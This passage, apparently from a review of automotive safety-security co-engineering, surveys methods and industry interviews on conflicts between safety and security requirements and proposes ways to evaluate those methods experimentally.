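Of the 68 methods, 49 (72%) offer no help with conflicts, though many of these have a different purpose, such as finding attacks that can cause accidents, and may do that well. Kavallieratos and colleagues were surprised by the lack of software, because the methods are too complex to use on real systems without it. Only 20 methods draw on safety or security standards. With the others, a company must work out for itself how the results fit into a HARA or TARA.

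These counts are six years old, and coverage has improved since then. TOMSAC and SafSecPat both have software and look for conflicts or harmful side effects. Few of the papers report any validation of their method, which is a more lasting problem. Kavallieratos and colleagues called for research on correctness, completeness and efficiency that would let engineers compare the methods.

A newer review, *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), covers 213 publications on how safety and security affect each other. Researchers have studied how security affects safety much more often than the reverse. They have also concentrated on harmful relations, including antagonism, and rarely analysed how one discipline could help the other.

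This emphasis on harm is consistent with the count of 49 methods that offer no help with conflicts, because a paper can describe how poor security harms safety, such as when a hacker disables the brakes, without containing two requirements that clash. The neglect of how safety measures can weaken security matters more for automated vehicles. When an attacker uses CAN's error counters to silence a healthy ECU, or blocks a cautious car with two boxes, a safety measure makes the attack possible.

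Evaluations of newer methods are still small. Pekaric and colleagues presented SAFT-GT to seven experts in a two-hour workshop with two surveys and three discussions. All seven had at least three years of experience in safety modelling, but their security modelling experience ranged from one to nine years. Experts can judge from a presentation whether a tool looks useful, but not whether it would find conflicts they would have missed.

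Fockel and colleagues showed the results of their generated trees to experts in the field, who judged them correct and complete. The software had traced 83 paths between attacks, failures and hazards in the smaller model and 171 in the larger one. However, confirming that such a list is complete requires an independent list for comparison, and the paper does not describe one. The tree that covers the plausibility check in fact leaves out an attack. Fockel and colleagues acknowledge that the same researchers designed and carried out the case study, and that two cases may be too few.

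### What companies do

The best-known survey of the car industry is by Huber and colleagues (2018). According to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, its main finding was that most organisations did not actively consider how safety and security requirements depend on each other. Huber and colleagues interviewed eight people, mostly safety managers, between February and September 2017. Their companies were based in Europe or had their headquarters there, and one worked in aviation.

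Only two of the eight interviewees described a process that considered both safety and security from the start. One kept the details confidential. The other's process used synchronisation points, but the company was still working out when to hold them and what to do at them. A third interviewee resolved conflicts by assessing which requirement had the more severe consequences. The remaining five described no method for handling conflicts.

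Eight interviews are too few to estimate a percentage for the industry, and the results are out of date. Three of the interviewees said that no security standard applied to them, so they dealt with security only if a customer asked for it and the budget allowed. Most manufacturers can no longer give that reason, because UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 have since been introduced. Other problems the interviewees described may have persisted, such as incompatible software tools and the difficulty of tracing a requirement through thousands of documents.

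#### Since Regulation 155

No comparable survey of conflicts in the car industry seems to have appeared since Regulation 155 took effect in 2021. The regulation requires authorities to assess each manufacturer's security management. Those assessments might show how companies handle conflicts, but authorities do not normally publish them.

The closest study is Fraunhofer AISEC's *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry*, an undated article based on interviews with security specialists at six vehicle manufacturers. Four of the six had some strategy for managing security risks across engineering, production and the servers that communicate with the vehicles. Even at those four, divisions often used their own terms and tools, rarely had compatible risk scales, and seldom shared damage scenarios.

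The interviews were about coordination between security teams, not conflicts with safety, but they suggest that Regulation 155 has not been enough to make departments compare their analyses. If two security teams in one company cannot compare their risk ratings, a safety team will probably find it even harder to compare its ASILs with those ratings.

In *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams*, Tahara, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) asked about conflicts directly, but in a different industry. (A PSIRT is a team that responds to security incidents in a company's products.) In January 2025, the researchers questioned seven people at five large Japanese suppliers of industrial control systems and robots. Six gave interviews and one only filled in a questionnaire.

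Some companies reported few conflicts between safety and security, but Tahara and colleagues do not take this as a sign of success. The companies assessed the two kinds of risk separately, so they missed conflicts, and security staff found it hard to argue once someone raised a safety risk. At one company, engineers wanted to encrypt messages but feared even a brief interruption, so they only checked whether anyone had altered them. Interviewees also described a shortage of people who understood both fields. One said that their experts were split "100:0 or 0:100", never 60:40.

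Most of these interviewees worked in security, whereas most of Huber and colleagues' worked in safety. Both groups said their companies tended to add security late. Their agreement makes the finding more credible, since each group might have been expected to blame the other, although neither study is large. Tahara and colleagues also propose a framework for resolving conflicts, in which the safety and security teams meet as soon as a conflict appears and add the solution to a shared library. The interviews support the need for such a framework, but none of the companies had tried it.

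BMW helped develop a tool for this work. Fraunhofer IEM's *Analysis of the interaction between security and safety measures*, an undated project page, describes interviews with BMW experts that led to a software prototype, apparently the one that Fockel and colleagues tested. The page doesn't give the number of interviews or any measured results. In a 2024 white paper, Fraunhofer IEM extended the analysis to derive test cases for the countermeasures as well. BMW's involvement shows that a large manufacturer found the problem worth paying for, but not that its engineers now use the software routinely or find more conflicts with it.

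### Comparisons between methods

A few researchers have applied two or more methods to the same system. Wei and Madnick used over-the-air software updates for vehicles to compare STPA-Sec with CHASSIS, which describes a system and its possible misuse in diagrams. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) reports that STPA-Sec identified more hazards, while CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle.

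The other comparisons involve vessels. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) tests three methods. Analysts found more hazards with CHASSIS, and with STPA combined with STPA-Sec, than with FMVEA, which extends the usual list of component failures to include vulnerabilities. However, the first two methods could take longer. Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues compared two methods on a design for an autonomous ship in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (2021). Two teams worked independently so that the results of one method could not influence the other.

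Using independent teams prevents one bias but introduces another, because with one team per method, a difference in results could come from either the method or the people. The effect of the people could be large, since Khastgir and colleagues' safety experts disagreed widely about the same hazards. These studies also compared how well the methods identify hazards or risks. A method that finds the most hazards may still miss a conflict between two measures, because finding one requires comparing the measures themselves.

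Safety researchers have run a more rigorous test. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply STPA, fault tree analysis, and failure mode and effects analysis to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirements than the other two, but it took inexperienced analysts longer. The students found all three about equally easy to understand and use. Students may not work like experienced engineers, and the experiment did not include security, but it shows that researchers can compare such methods under controlled conditions.

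### What a better test would look like

Researchers would learn more from an experiment that gives a conflict table to only some, randomly chosen teams if they knew how many conflicts the material contained. They could plant 20 conflicts in the requirements and measures for automatic braking, some obvious and some harder to spot because they involve three requirements. They could then count missed conflicts and false alarms as well as the conflicts found.

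A study needs enough teams to detect the table's effect. Suppose teams find 50% of the conflicts on average without the table and 65% with it, and individual teams typically differ from their group's average by 15 percentage points. Researchers would then need about 16 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With three engineers per team, that is 96 people, which helps to explain why nobody has done such a study and why researchers often recruit students.

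Planted conflicts are also limited to those the researchers thought of. In a real project, nobody knows the total number of conflicts, but two independent teams can estimate it. Suppose team A finds 12 conflicts, team B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's conflicts, so it probably found about half of all conflicts, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16 different conflicts, so about four are still undiscovered.

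This calculation assumes that every conflict is equally easy to find. Many teams will notice that encryption adds delay, but few will notice that a repair needs a certificate. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate of hidden conflicts is too low. A manufacturer could still use the estimate as a lower limit, but a second team would have to repeat the comparison.

#### Following vehicles onto the road

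A method should reduce harm on the road, but accident statistics are a poor way to measure whether it does. In the invented braking example, the discard and timeout designs differed by only seven collisions a year. A fleet of a million cars has thousands of collisions a year for other reasons, so investigators would not notice the difference unless they knew that an ECU had rejected a genuine brake request.

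Manufacturers could record more frequent events instead, such as genuine messages that were rejected, needless stops after a security alarm, and repairs delayed by missing certificates. They could also record when they discovered each conflict. If a company found 40 conflicts in one model, 10 of them after it had finalized the design, its methods had missed at least a quarter when changes were still cheap. Comparing that share between projects would be informative even without an experiment, although a falling share could also mean that engineers had stopped looking for late conflicts.

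The benefit against attacks is harder to measure, because a fleet without a successful attack may be well protected or may never have been seriously attacked. Hired testers can provide some evidence by attacking the vehicle before its release and checking whether the security measures stop the attacks without disabling a safety function.

### One analysis or two?

The lack of such evidence has left unresolved an old dispute over whether engineers should merge safety and security analyses. *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements* (Eames and Moffett, 1999) concluded that in most situations it was "inappropriate to attempt to unify" the techniques, and recommended "harmonising techniques from each domain" instead (quoted in Sabaliauskaite and colleagues). Researchers call merging the analyses the unified approach and harmonising them the integrated approach, although "aligned" would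 describe harmonising better, because the two analyses remain separate.

The argument against merging safety and security analysis into a single technique is that it can give engineers a poorer understanding of the system and prevent a thorough analysis of either kind of risk. STPA-Sec, for example, treats security problems as threats to safety, so it identifies only the security goals that affect safety. An analyst who used it for door locks might never write down that the doors should keep out thieves, and would then miss the conflict with the need to unlock them after a crash.

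Kavallieratos and colleagues, however, observe that unified methods tend to produce fewer conflicts than aligned ones. This could be because engineers who consider both disciplines together avoid writing incompatible requirements, or because the analysis is shallower and overlooks conflicts, as in the door example. We can't tell which from the number of conflicts a method reports, so an experiment needs a known number of planted conflicts. Kavallieratos and colleagues favour aligned methods that would prevent conflicts by design, but say that these do not yet exist.

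Harmonising safety and security requirements is also harder in a large company. One person or a small team can do it fairly easily for a simple product. Some work with TTool, the program that checks SysML-Sec models, relies on this assumption. A car manufacturer has separate departments and many suppliers, and has to show compliance with a separate standard for each discipline. Even if it merged the analyses, it would still have to produce the results that each standard requires.

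Skoglund and colleagues come closest to testing this by comparing separate and joint safety and security work on a positioning component for automated driving. Their joint version coordinated the HARA and the TARA but kept them as two analyses, so it supports alignment more than merging. They reached most of their conclusions by modelling the development process, and did not count the problems that two teams actually missed.

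Safety and security engineers can share more in testing than in analysis. They can use the same simulations, test benches and vehicles because most of the tests that the standards require check general quality, such as whether the software copes with unexpected input. A company can therefore save work by combining its test facilities.

The order of the safety and security analyses may matter. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* describes a study of an autonomous boat in which analysts found more safety risks when they did the security analysis first, the reverse of the usual order in STPA. This is a reason to return to the HARA after finishing the TARA, though one study of a boat is not enough to settle the best order for cars.

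The available evidence is enough to reject running separate safety and security analyses without comparing them, because the Japanese interviews show how conflicts stay hidden when companies do this. The evidence does not show whether merging or aligning the analyses finds more conflicts. For a large manufacturer, alignment is the more practical choice for now, since it keeps the company's existing specialists and documents. But it works only if the teams meet and compare their results, and the interviews suggest that many companies find this difficult.
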